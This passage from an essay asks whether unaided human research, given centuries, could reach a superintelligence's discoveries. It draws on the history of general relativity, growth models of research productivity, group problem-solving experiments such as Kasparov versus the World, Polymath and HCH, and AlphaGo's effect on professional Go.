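General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is the usual example of a theory that depended on one person. The physicist Leopold Infeld, who worked with Einstein in the 1930s, recalled that Einstein agreed others would soon have found special relativity, his 1905 theory, but doubted that anyone would have found general relativity by then.

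The mathematician David Hilbert didn't discover general relativity independently, although he submitted a paper on the subject on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented his final equations. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on his unfinished theory that summer. In 1997 the historians Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel also reported that the surviving printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper don't contain the final equations in explicit form, though part of one page is missing.

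Historians seldom estimate how long others would have taken to make the same discovery. Renn and his colleagues stress how much Einstein shared with his contemporaries. After 1905, every physicist could see that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. Several people tried to resolve the conflict, and by 1913 Gunnar Nordström in Finland had a consistent theory. It was simpler than Einstein's but wrong, because it predicted that gravity doesn't bend light and slightly worsened the known error in Mercury's predicted orbit. Stachel has written a counterfactual history in which a physicist named Newstein reaches the core idea more easily, using a mathematical tool that was actually developed only after 1915.

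Particle physicists later found another route to general relativity. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down equations for the kind of particle that could carry gravity, and in the 1950s and 1960s Suraj Gupta, Robert Kraichnan and Richard Feynman argued that making such a theory consistent leads to Einstein's equations. They already knew those equations, and might have needed longer without them. A delay of several decades seems a reasonable guess, while several centuries seems unlikely. Since the question gives human society enough time, general relativity would still count as within its reach after such a delay.

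### Would a separate science reach the same theories?

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, observes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving inevitability convincingly would require running history more than once. Wars have come closest to doing this. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists on each side cited the other side's papers 85% less than before. The titles of their papers grew less alike every year until the war ended, which suggests that the two groups were working on different topics rather than duplicating each other's work.

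The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. After the Soviet Union opened up, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Neither case is a clean experiment, since both sides had read the same journals before the separation and some work still reached the other side. The cases show that separated communities ask different questions, but not that they would give incompatible answers to the same question.

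Philosophers of science disagree about whether any equally successful investigation of the same subject would have to reach results equivalent to ours. Inevitabilists say it would, while contingentists say that a different physics, perhaps one without quarks, could have been just as successful without being equivalent to ours. Ian Hacking, who posed the question in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), rated himself 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most contingentist.

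The historian and philosopher James Cushing argued in 1994 that Louis de Broglie's version of quantum theory could have become the standard one if a few events in the 1920s had gone differently. De Broglie proposed in 1927 that quantum particles have definite positions and that a wave guides them. Most physicists preferred the view of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg that a particle has no definite position until someone measures it. David Bohm revived de Broglie's idea in 1952 and showed that it gives the same predictions as the standard theory for ordinary quantum experiments. But the two theories share their central equation, so someone who thinks discoveries are inevitable can answer that physicists would have reached the same physics and only interpreted it differently.

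Inevitabilists also ask contingentists to produce the rival science or stop talking about it. The philosopher Léna Soler, who edited *Science As It Could Have Been* (2015) with Emiliano Trizio and Andrew Pickering, thinks this demand is unfair. Our physics took thousands of people several generations to develop, and no philosopher can build another one alone. This is a fair defence, but contingentism remains a possibility with few worked examples.

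If the inevitabilists are right, and if a superintelligence investigating nature counts as one more successful investigator, then people who persist with the same questions will arrive at theories equivalent to its own, and the difference will be how long each took. But the inevitabilists' claim covers only investigations that succeed, so someone can believe that all successful physics converges and still think that human physics will stall before it gets there.

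If the contingentists are right, people may never arrive at the superintelligence's theory, even with unlimited time, because they could keep improving a different one forever. This counts as falling short if they have to produce the same text, but not if something equally good is enough. For an engineer designing a bridge, for example, either theory would do if both predict how much the bridge will carry.

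Finding the forty-page proof depends less on historical accident, because mathematicians have already asked the question and any valid proof will answer it. But a machine might also prove theorems about objects that no human has thought of defining. Mathematicians could spend the same 500 years proving other excellent theorems without ever defining those objects.

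## Economic models: does human research reach every result if it continues?

If research continues long enough, the order in which people make discoveries may not matter. Bostrom (2009) develops this idea in *The Future of Humanity* as the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological efforts "effectively cease".

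His reason is that a neglected technology usually gets easier to develop while people work on other things. They may achieve the same capability in another way, or general progress may make the neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Once engines were light enough, for example, the Wright brothers could pay for their aeroplane with money from their bicycle shop.

Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, which would be a limit on human reach. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. He therefore offers the conjecture as a plausible idea that may have exceptions.

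The conjecture also covers only basic capabilities, such as being able to fly, and not details such as the design of a particular aircraft. It could therefore be true even if nobody ever found the forty-page proof. And since AI is itself a possible technology, people could satisfy the conjecture by building a superintelligence, but the unaided human baseline rules that out.

The answer also depends on whether research continues. In three of the four kinds of future Bostrom discusses (extinction, repeated collapse and a permanent plateau), it might not. An economic model of research gives a rough idea of how long it would have to continue.

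### The model

The model treats all useful knowledge as one quantity, A, and describes how fast research adds to it:

dA/dt = θ × L × A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by how productive it makes the economy.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises in a year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that describes how much each researcher contributes.
- β describes how quickly further improvements get harder as A rises.

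Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, which is θL/A^β. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is 3, maintaining the same percentage growth takes eight times as many researchers each time A doubles.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

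The best-known attempt to measure β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. To estimate that number, they divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, because the same budget pays for fewer researchers when wages are high.

They then look for cases where they can measure both research and its results. The most famous is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For farming, they compare spending on seed research with yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. For medicine, they compare the number of scientific publications on cancer and heart disease with the fall in deaths. They also study individual firms and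 the whole American economy. Almost everywhere, they find that research effort has risen sharply while research productivity has fallen.

From 1970 to 2015, the American drug industry's research effort grew ninefold, but the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares this kind of decline in research productivity to fishing in a deep pond. People first catch the fish that are near the surface and easy to fool, so each new fish takes longer to catch.

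*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) summarises these case studies with a β of about 3. Using two other wage adjustments, *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports 2.5 and 2.6 for the whole economy, but only 0.2 for Moore's law and as much as 6.4 for corn. By one measure, the productivity of cotton research even rose. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) finds the same general decline among firms in China and Germany, so it isn't limited to the United States.

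The disagreement about these results is partly about what counts as "harder". Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That gain is 1.5% of a 100-bushel yield but only 1% of a 150-bushel yield. So ideas got harder to find if progress is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in bushels.

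### How long a tenfold rise takes

Suppose that the number of researchers never changes and that A starts at 1. Its growth rate today, which we can call g, is then θL. To find out what happens later, we can follow A^β instead of A:

1. Multiply both sides of the model's equation by βA^(β−1). The left side is now the yearly rise in A^β.
2. On the right, the powers of A cancel out and leave βθL, which is βg.
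3. A^β therefore rises by the same amount every year, and after t years it is 1 + βgt.

With a β of 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, A³ rises by 0.03 every year. For A to grow from 1 to 10, A³ has to rise by 999, which takes 999/0.03 = 33,300 years.

Since A^β never stops rising, A eventually passes every level. Jones likewise argues that a constant population would raise living standards without limit, but ever more slowly. By the end of the 33,300 years, growth has slowed to 0.001% a year, so someone who lived for a century would see productivity rise by 0.1%. Boudry and colleagues expected a limit to science to feel like a slowdown, but people in this model would experience such a slowdown even though there is no limit.

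The time needed depends heavily on β. With a constant number of researchers and 1% growth at the start, the model gives these times in years:

| β | A doubles | A rises tenfold | A rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 150 | 4,950 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 233 | 33,300 | 33 million |

There is good reason to think 3 is too high. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that the share of American workers who do research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people with the most talent for research were mostly doing it already, the newcomers have lowered researchers' average ability. The earnings data fit this explanation, since people who leave research earn less than those who stay. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017.

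This decline will end when the share of researchers stops rising, so it isn't a permanent feature of ideas. In these models, long-run growth is population growth divided by β. Correcting for the decline makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which means dividing β by 1.85. This lowers a β of 3 to about 1.6 and shortens the tenfold rise from 33,300 years to 2,500.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether productivity is a good measure of ideas. They matched American firms to their patents from 1977 onwards and found that the number of patents per research dollar had gone up. A firm that raised its research spending by 1% got about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Firms with more new patents also grew faster, and this link did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents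 didn't explain fell.

If Fort and colleagues are right, society isn't running out of ideas, and something else holds back the economy, perhaps regulation, a lack of competition, or firms learning less from one another. But patents cover only some of the ideas people have, and the others might be getting harder to find, as they acknowledge. They found similar increases when they counted only patents that later inventors cited, or only those that broke new ground, so a rise in trivial patents probably doesn't explain the result.

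The biggest assumption is that the equation holds for so long. The evidence covers about 85 years, in which American productivity rose roughly fourfold. An equation in which A levels off at 50 might fit those years just as well, and if it were correct, A would never reach 100. Economists chose an equation with no ceiling on A without having discovered that none exists.

### If the population shrinks

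Assuming a constant number of researchers may be too optimistic. To keep a population constant, women need to have slightly more than two children on average. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones uses, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.4 in Japan.

Suppose the number of researchers falls by 0.5% every year, forever. All future research then adds up to only 200 years of research at today's level. With a β of 3 and knowledge initially growing by 1% a year, A³ rises by 0.03 × 200 = 6, from 1 to 7. The cube root of 7 is about 1.9, so knowledge never reaches twice its present level.

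If the population shrinks at a rate η, knowledge levels off at (1 + βg/η)^(1/β) times today's level, which matches the formula Jones derives. In his example, the population shrinks by 1% a year and income per person ends up 60% to 90% higher than today, depending on the values he uses. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result. With a β of 3, a tenfold rise would be possible only if the population shrank by less than 0.003% a year.

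In this example, research never stops at a particular date. But if the population falls by 0.5% a year, it shrinks from 8 billion to one person in about 4,600 years and does most of its research in the first two centuries. Bostrom's phrase "effectively cease" should perhaps cover this case. A civilisation could keep doing research for as long as it existed and still fail to complete its technology.

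A population decline lasting thousands of years is far from certain. Some groups have many more children than average, and if their descendants do too, the population will eventually grow again. Jones mentions this possibility and gives the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel as an example. But the model also assumes that knowledge is never lost, and the navy's experience with scurvy shows that this is wrong. In Tasmania, a more extreme case, the technology of a small, isolated population declined over thousands of years.

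### A thousand times the effort

Now suppose that AI systems join in and there is suddenly 1,000 times as much research effort. A³ then rises 1,000 times as fast, and the tenfold rise takes 33 years instead of 33,300. (Forecasts of a century of progress in a decade need a speed-up of only about ten.)

A thousand times as many researchers would probably do less than a thousand times as much useful work, because some would duplicate others' work. Economists allow for this by giving L an exponent below 1. With an exponent of 0.75, 1,000 times the effort counts as only 178 times as much, and the tenfold rise takes 187 years.

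But that figure combines inconsistent numbers. If duplication wastes some effort, the large increases in research since the 1930s were smaller than they looked, so ideas can't have become harder to find as quickly. Jones therefore pairs an exponent of 0.75 with a β of about 2. The tenfold rise then takes 4,950 years without the extra effort and 28 years with it. The two consistent versions therefore differ widely in how long people would need by themselves, but hardly at all in how long they would need with the extra effort.

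These calculations treat AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers. Thorstad's reason for doing so is that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He grants that AI might be better than people at mastering what others have already found, but he thinks that once any sensible investigator has made the easy discoveries, the rest will be harder. This seems right but incomplete, because how hard a problem is also depends on who is trying to solve it. If a quality superintelligence had better concepts, it might find some of our deepest problems easy. The model can represent this only by raising θ, which just makes the same research go faster.

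Even if AI only speeds up research, that speed could determine whether people ever get the results. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 0.01% chance of a collapse that ends research for good. The chance of avoiding one for 33,300 years is 0.9999^33,300, or about 4%. For 4,950 years it is 61%, and for 33 years it is 99.7%.

So even if a civilisation could reach every level of knowledge given time, it might have only a 4% chance of lasting long enough to do so. If the collapses were temporary and people kept enough of their libraries, they could start again and would lose only time.

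### What markets search for

The model includes the amount of research people do but not how they choose what to work on. Much of that choice depends on markets, and some people see markets as a kind of mind that already knows more than any person could.

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" makes the classic case that an economy can use knowledge nobody could collect in one place. Most of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, such as a shipper who knows which boats are half empty. Prices lead people to act as if somebody had collected it all. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine.

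Hayek's argument shows that a society can solve a problem that none of its members could state in full. A price can combine knowledge that people already have, such as a shipper's knowledge of half-empty boats, but nobody yet knows the idea behind an undiscovered proof. Markets help with discovery mainly by offering rewards to people who look for new ideas.

Those rewards are small compared with the value of people's discoveries. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the benefits of their innovations since 1948. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. At that rate, an invention worth $1 billion to society earns its inventor $22 million. If it costs $100 million to develop, no firm will develop it for profit, even though society would gain ten times the cost.

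Firms also avoid research that takes a long time, because they usually file for a patent before the trials begin, and longer trials use up more of the patent's 20 years. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied this in cancer drugs in 2015. A trial that has to show that patients live longer takes more time if they have an early cancer, which they may survive for many years, than if most of them would otherwise die soon. From 1973 to 2011, researchers ran more than 17,000 trials for patients whose cancer had come back, about 6,000 for patients with cancer that hadn't spread, and only about 500 on prevention.

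The difference could mean that treatments for early cancers are harder to improve, or that sicker patients are more willing to join trials. But for blood cancers, regulators often accept a measurement such as a blood count in place of survival, so trials are short even when patients live for a long time, and firms don't neglect the patients with better prospects. Budish, Roin and Williams estimated that the Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the shortage of long trials.

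A society can therefore be able to find a treatment, and continue doing research for centuries, without looking for it. This is the second way Bostrom said his conjecture could fail. Governments, universities and charities fill some of these gaps, and they pay for most pure mathematics, since nobody can patent a theorem. But their budgets are limited, fashion affects what they fund, and there are far more possible questions than people to work on them.

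Better incentives could speed up research a great deal without any AI. Roughly ten million people in the world do research full-time, or about one in 800. If one person in eight did research, there would be 100 times as much effort, and by the simplest version of the model the tenfold rise would take 333 years. It would actually take longer, because the new researchers would have less talent for research on average and would duplicate more work. Enough people would also have to keep producing food. Markets might not supply the extra research if the world's population is shrinking, because a small population offers inventors few customers. In some growth models, the incentive for research then disappears altogether.

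### What one number leaves out

A measures how productive people's ideas make them, and two societies can be equally productive while knowing different things. For example, a society without anaesthesia could reach the same level of A as one with it by making better steel. So even when the model implies that people will reach every level of A, it doesn't imply that they will find every idea.

An endless series of discoveries can still leave things out. Someone who writes down 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on will eventually pass any number you choose, but will never write 7. Human research might likewise continue forever, and make people richer without limit, without ever reaching the ideas that depend on a concept humans can't form. We can't learn from the model whether such ideas exist, because A would follow the same curve either way.

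The choice of measure matters too. Chips that double in density every two years for 43 years become about 3 million times as dense, but they didn't make the economy 3 million times as productive. β is only 0.2 for Moore's law because research effort rose just 18-fold, which is very little next to the increase in density. Chip research looks astonishingly successful when measured by density, even though it is part of an economy where progress takes steadily more research effort.

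Most theorems never make anything cheaper to produce, so the forty-page proof might not affect A at all. In that case, productivity figures would be the same whether mathematicians found the proof next year or never.

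## Experiments with groups: can many people replace one more able mind?

In the growth models, researchers are interchangeable, so enough ordinary ones can always do the work of an exceptional one. Some people go further and suggest that firms, states and science may already be superintelligences, and that a machine would only be a faster one. A rocket company, for example, designs rockets that no engineer could design alone.

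### Are organisations already superintelligent?

According to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, organisations outperform their members in several ways. Ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors could. Members of a group also catch one another's mistakes.

AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, argues that organisations excel only at work that splits into many human-sized pieces. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. The site also says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. That may be true, but nobody has tested it, and physics also had people of above-average ability,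 such as Hilbert and Nordström.

A commenter under the AI Impacts page proposes a stricter test. Ordinary players have no reason to expect to find a better move than a modern chess program's, and if a firm were that far above people, nobody could point out its mistakes. Yet a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had already noticed the problem. Someone replied that such superiority is relative, so a firm could lag behind the best human institutions and still teach us something about minds greater than one person's. The test shows that firms often fail to use what somebody already knows, but it doesn't show what people could find out in 500 years.

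### The best of many suggestions

A simple model shows how numbers might make up for ability, and at what price. Suppose that everyone suggests one solution to a problem, that the quality of the suggestions follows a bell curve, and that the group always picks the best. We can measure that best suggestion in standard deviations above the average one:

| Number of suggestions | Expected quality of the best |
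|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

If a mind's typical suggestion were 8 standard deviations above the human average, people would need about 900 trillion suggestions to match it once. If all 8 billion people made a new one every day, this would take a little over 300 years. Matching a mind 10 standard deviations above the average would take about 25 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. The model has no ceiling, so more time can always make up for less ability, but a modest increase in the mind's ability greatly increases the time needed.

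The model overestimates groups by assuming that people think independently and can always recognise the best suggestion, but it underestimates them by assuming that nobody improves on anyone else's idea. We also don't know whether a bell curve describes the quality of ideas so far from the average. Experiments with real groups at least show what happens when people can talk to each other.

### Kasparov versus the World

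In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 advised his opponents, the World Team. According to Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), the organisers published Kasparov's move and the coaches' recommendations every other day at three in the afternoon, and players had until nine the next morning to vote. Under the rules in Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), they could choose a coach's move or one of their own, and the move with the most votes was played.

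*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Most saw only the coaches' recommendations. A minority discussed the game on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, coordinated much of this work. She had found a new tenth move, which Kasparov later called an important contribution to chess. She also kept a public record of the lines of play people had examined, with the best replies to each, so that they didn't repeat one another's analysis. From the 10th move to the 50th, the voters always followed her recommendation.

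Kasparov won narrowly, after 62 moves and four months. Chess databases that give the result of perfect play for every seven-piece position later showed that the game was a draw until the World Team's 54th move. The game was therefore already lost by move 58, when a delayed email kept Krush's advice from reaching the voters on time, though many players blamed the email for the defeat. Krush had recommended the losing move. Another coach, Etienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that draws, so the World Team had found the right answer but did not choose it.

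Kasparov said afterwards that he had read the World Team's forum during the game, so he could see which replies his opponents feared and which they had overlooked. This seriously weakens his victory as evidence that a large group can't make up for lower individual ability.

Other features of the game favoured the crowd. The crowd included several grandmasters, one of whom, Alexander Khalifman, won a world championship title during the match. Each side had a day or more per move, which removed much of the advantage of calculating quickly. Both sides also used chess programs, so neither played unaided.

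The gap in ability was also fairly small. Khalifman's rating was roughly 200 points below Kasparov's, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 76% of the game points. At a gap of 800 rating points, the stronger player should score 99%. The World Team nearly made up a gap of about 200 points, which is little evidence about whether a group could make up one of 800.

Later games had larger crowds. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 people in 2024. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew with 143,000 people who had five coaches. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on the fifth move of that game, 35% of the votes went to a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it failed by only 700 votes. Some of the crowd may have had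 help from a computer, since an ordinary one now plays chess far better than Carlsen.

### Three people against the best of three

Each of these games pitted one crowd against one champion, with nothing to compare the result to. Psychologists can make fairer comparisons on smaller problems. Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues used a code-breaking puzzle in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a secret order, and solvers try to work out which is which. On each turn they propose a sum, such as A + B, and get the answer in letters.

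If the sum of two letters is DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. A cleverer question is to ask for the sum of all ten letters. The ten digits always add up to 45, so the two letters in the answer stand for 4 and 5.

Laughlin and his colleagues compared each group with the best of the same number of people working alone. This is a demanding comparison because a group could easily do worse than its best member would have done alone. But groups of three, four and five asked more complex questions and needed fewer turns than the best individuals. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) found the same advantage for groups of three on similar puzzles.

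Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. AI Impacts describes a similar result from 1952, when Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions. Groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Larger groups help more with some other tasks. When people estimated an object's weight in a 1924 study, averaging more people's estimates gave a more accurate result, because individual errors tended to cancel out.

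In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved logical and verbal problems much more often than individuals did, but nobody solved the last two problems, alone or in a group. No one proposed a right answer to those two. The groups were still good at eliminating wrong answers to them, since most of the suggestions they rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them.

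### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports that one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' performance. In intelligence tests for individuals, one factor typically accounts for 30% to 50%.

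The factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members, which suggested that how people work together matters more than how clever each of them is. If that were true in general, a society might greatly improve its thinking without needing more able people.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 19 samples with 1,359 groups in *g versus c*. Woolley and her collaborators had found the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* describes one of those failures, in which people communicated only by text and groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another.

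Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data don't support a general factor of collective intelligence. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018), and the disagreement continues. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley's *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), based on 1,356 groups, supports a more complicated picture, with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between a group's score and how evenly its members take turns to speak, how well they read emotions, or how many are women, all of which Woolley and her colleagues had thought important.

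This dispute has limited bearing on the question about superintelligence because the factor only compares groups with other groups. Even if it is real, it doesn't show whether a group of five can do what one much more able person can, or whether five thousand could do what no person can. The sessions also lasted no more than an hour or two, which is enough time to unscramble words but not to develop a new concept.

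### Polymath

Open collaborations in mathematics come closer to real research. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a hard problem together by posting every idea, however small, in public. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses in many dimensions. According to the theorem, if you mark any fixed share of the squares, even 1%, the marked squares must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

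In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. They published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath. This was impressively fast, but it wasn't a case of many ordinary minds replacing a great one, because Gowers and another leading contributor, Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

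A later Polymath project shows more clearly what such a group adds. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Tao started a Polymath project that reduced that number to 4,680 within months. Then James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, found a different method and reached 600 by himself. Tao had the same idea independently. The group adopted the new method and reduced the number to 246 by April 2014.

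In this case individuals found the new methods, and the group was very good at improving them. That task suited a crowd because a smaller number was visibly better than a larger one, and people could work on different parts of the argument at the same time. But Zhang and Maynard also belonged to a larger group, the mathematical profession. They built on earlier papers and were two of the many people who had thought about prime gaps. Their success is evidence that some steps happen in one person's mind, but also that a large profession can include people able to take them.

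### HCH

Everyone in these groups could think about a problem for as long as they liked. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary system in which each person's time is limited. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to help them. Christiano calls this self-referring system HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

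In effect, the person can pass any part of the question to a copy of herself, and that copy can pass smaller parts to other copies, with each working only briefly. Christiano was looking for something safe for AI systems to imitate, but HCH is also an idealised test of whether thought can be divided. All the copies have the same ability, so the system can outperform one copy only through the number of copies and how their work is organised.

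Suppose that each copy works for 15 minutes and asks ten questions, and that there are eight levels of copies below the first person. Together, these roughly 111 million people do almost 14,000 years of full-time work. If each level adds 15 minutes, the answer arrives in two and a quarter hours.

The copies would be well suited to checking the forty-page proof. The first person gives each part of the proof to a different copy, and the copies divide the parts further until each has a single step to check. It is much less clear how they would find the proof. They could all suggest approaches, but someone has to see which one is promising, and that may take more than 15 minutes.

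Unlimited copies of a person wouldn't need to see how to prove something, because they could check every possible text. There are 10^1431 texts of 1,000 characters. If each copy divides its share among ten others, it takes 1,431 levels to reach copies with only one text to check. At 15 minutes per level, they would find any proof of that length in about 15 days, but there would have to be vastly more of them than there are atoms in the visible universe. Like Bostrom's poodles, they could also run a program that none of them understood.

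HCH therefore helps with the question about human society only if the number of copies is realistic and the copies divide the problem by understanding it. Whether they could do so depends on what a person gains from studying a subject for years. Someone who believes that thought can be divided can say that an expert's knowledge consists of many small pieces, which copies could write down and look up when needed. A sceptic can answer that experts also develop a sense of which ideas fit together, which they can't write down in a form that a stranger can use within 15 minutes.

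### Passing a problem along

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried a simple version of this with programmers. They worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. One of the easiest is to find the sum of all numbers below 1,000 that are multiples of 3 or 5. Harder ones need a mathematical idea, because the obvious program would take far too long to run. Each programmer worked for about ten minutes, then left notes for the next, who had to continue from the notes alone.

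The relays could solve easier problems but struggled with harder ones, mainly because of the handovers. A programmer who reads 200 words a minute spends half of a ten-minute turn on 1,000 words of notes, and all of it on 2,000. Shorter notes leave out the reasons for earlier choices, so the next programmer must either trust an approach that may be wrong or start again.

It may still be possible to divide these problems, despite the failures. The programmers had little practice in writing such notes, and better rules about what to record might have helped. To measure how much the handovers hurt performance, an experimenter would also need to give programmers working alone the same total time on the same problems.

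A mathematician can think about one problem for forty years, while the programmers had ten-minute turns, but a career is still a turn of limited length. If a proof depended on an idea that took 1,000 years of continuous thought to develop, mathematicians would have the same trouble as the programmers. Each generation would have to learn from notes what the previous one had understood, and might spend whole careers catching up. A machine that kept one line of thought going would not have to hand anything over. People have usually escaped this problem by finding simpler ways to teach old ideas, and nobody knows whether they always can.

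### Five generations of wheels

All these groups worked for between an hour and about a year. The question allows centuries, during which people die, train successors and leave behind libraries. No experiment can last that long, but researchers who study how culture accumulates can imitate this turnover with short generations.

In an experiment published in 2019 by the anthropologist Maxime Derex and three colleagues, participants had to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. They worked in chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each.

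The chains produced good wheels that none of their members understood. The wheels became much faster from one person to the next, but people at the end of a chain did no better than those at the beginning when tested on which of two wheels would be faster.

In a second version, people also passed on a written theory of what made a wheel fast, but this didn't make the wheels any faster. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the centre and how they are balanced around it. Most people's theories covered only one of these factors, and people who inherited such a theory tended to experiment with that factor and neglect the other.

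Generations of people can therefore produce a design that none of them understands, which gives some support to the claim that society can match a superintelligence given time. But the wheel was an easy case because it had only four weights, every attempt gave a speed within seconds, and people could keep whichever arrangement was slightly better. Someone looking for the forty-page proof has no such measure of progress, because an unfinished proof could be one step from completion or a dead end.

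## Game-playing machines: what people could and could not learn from them

Every game of Go or chess has a clear result, as every attempt with the wheels did, but people have been improving at these games for centuries instead of minutes. Each generation learned from the recorded games of earlier ones. Then, within a few years, machines became much stronger than any person. We can therefore ask what players had missed after centuries of practice, and how much of it they could learn from the machines.

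Researchers can also use a program that beats every professional to estimate how good a professional's move was in 1950, when nobody could have said exactly.

### Sixty-six years of professional Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Any beginner could have placed the stone there, but professionals would not have thought it a good move.

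Later programs were stronger still. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has ever been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. This is an extrapolation, because a rating that high can come only from games between programs.

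In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used another such program, KataGo, to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game, because players seem to learn most from AI about the early stages. For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97.

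The scores hardly rose between 1950 and 2016, and then they climbed steeply. Games also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made its sequence of moves different from any earlier sequence in the archive. That move had been coming later and later as the archive grew, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier.

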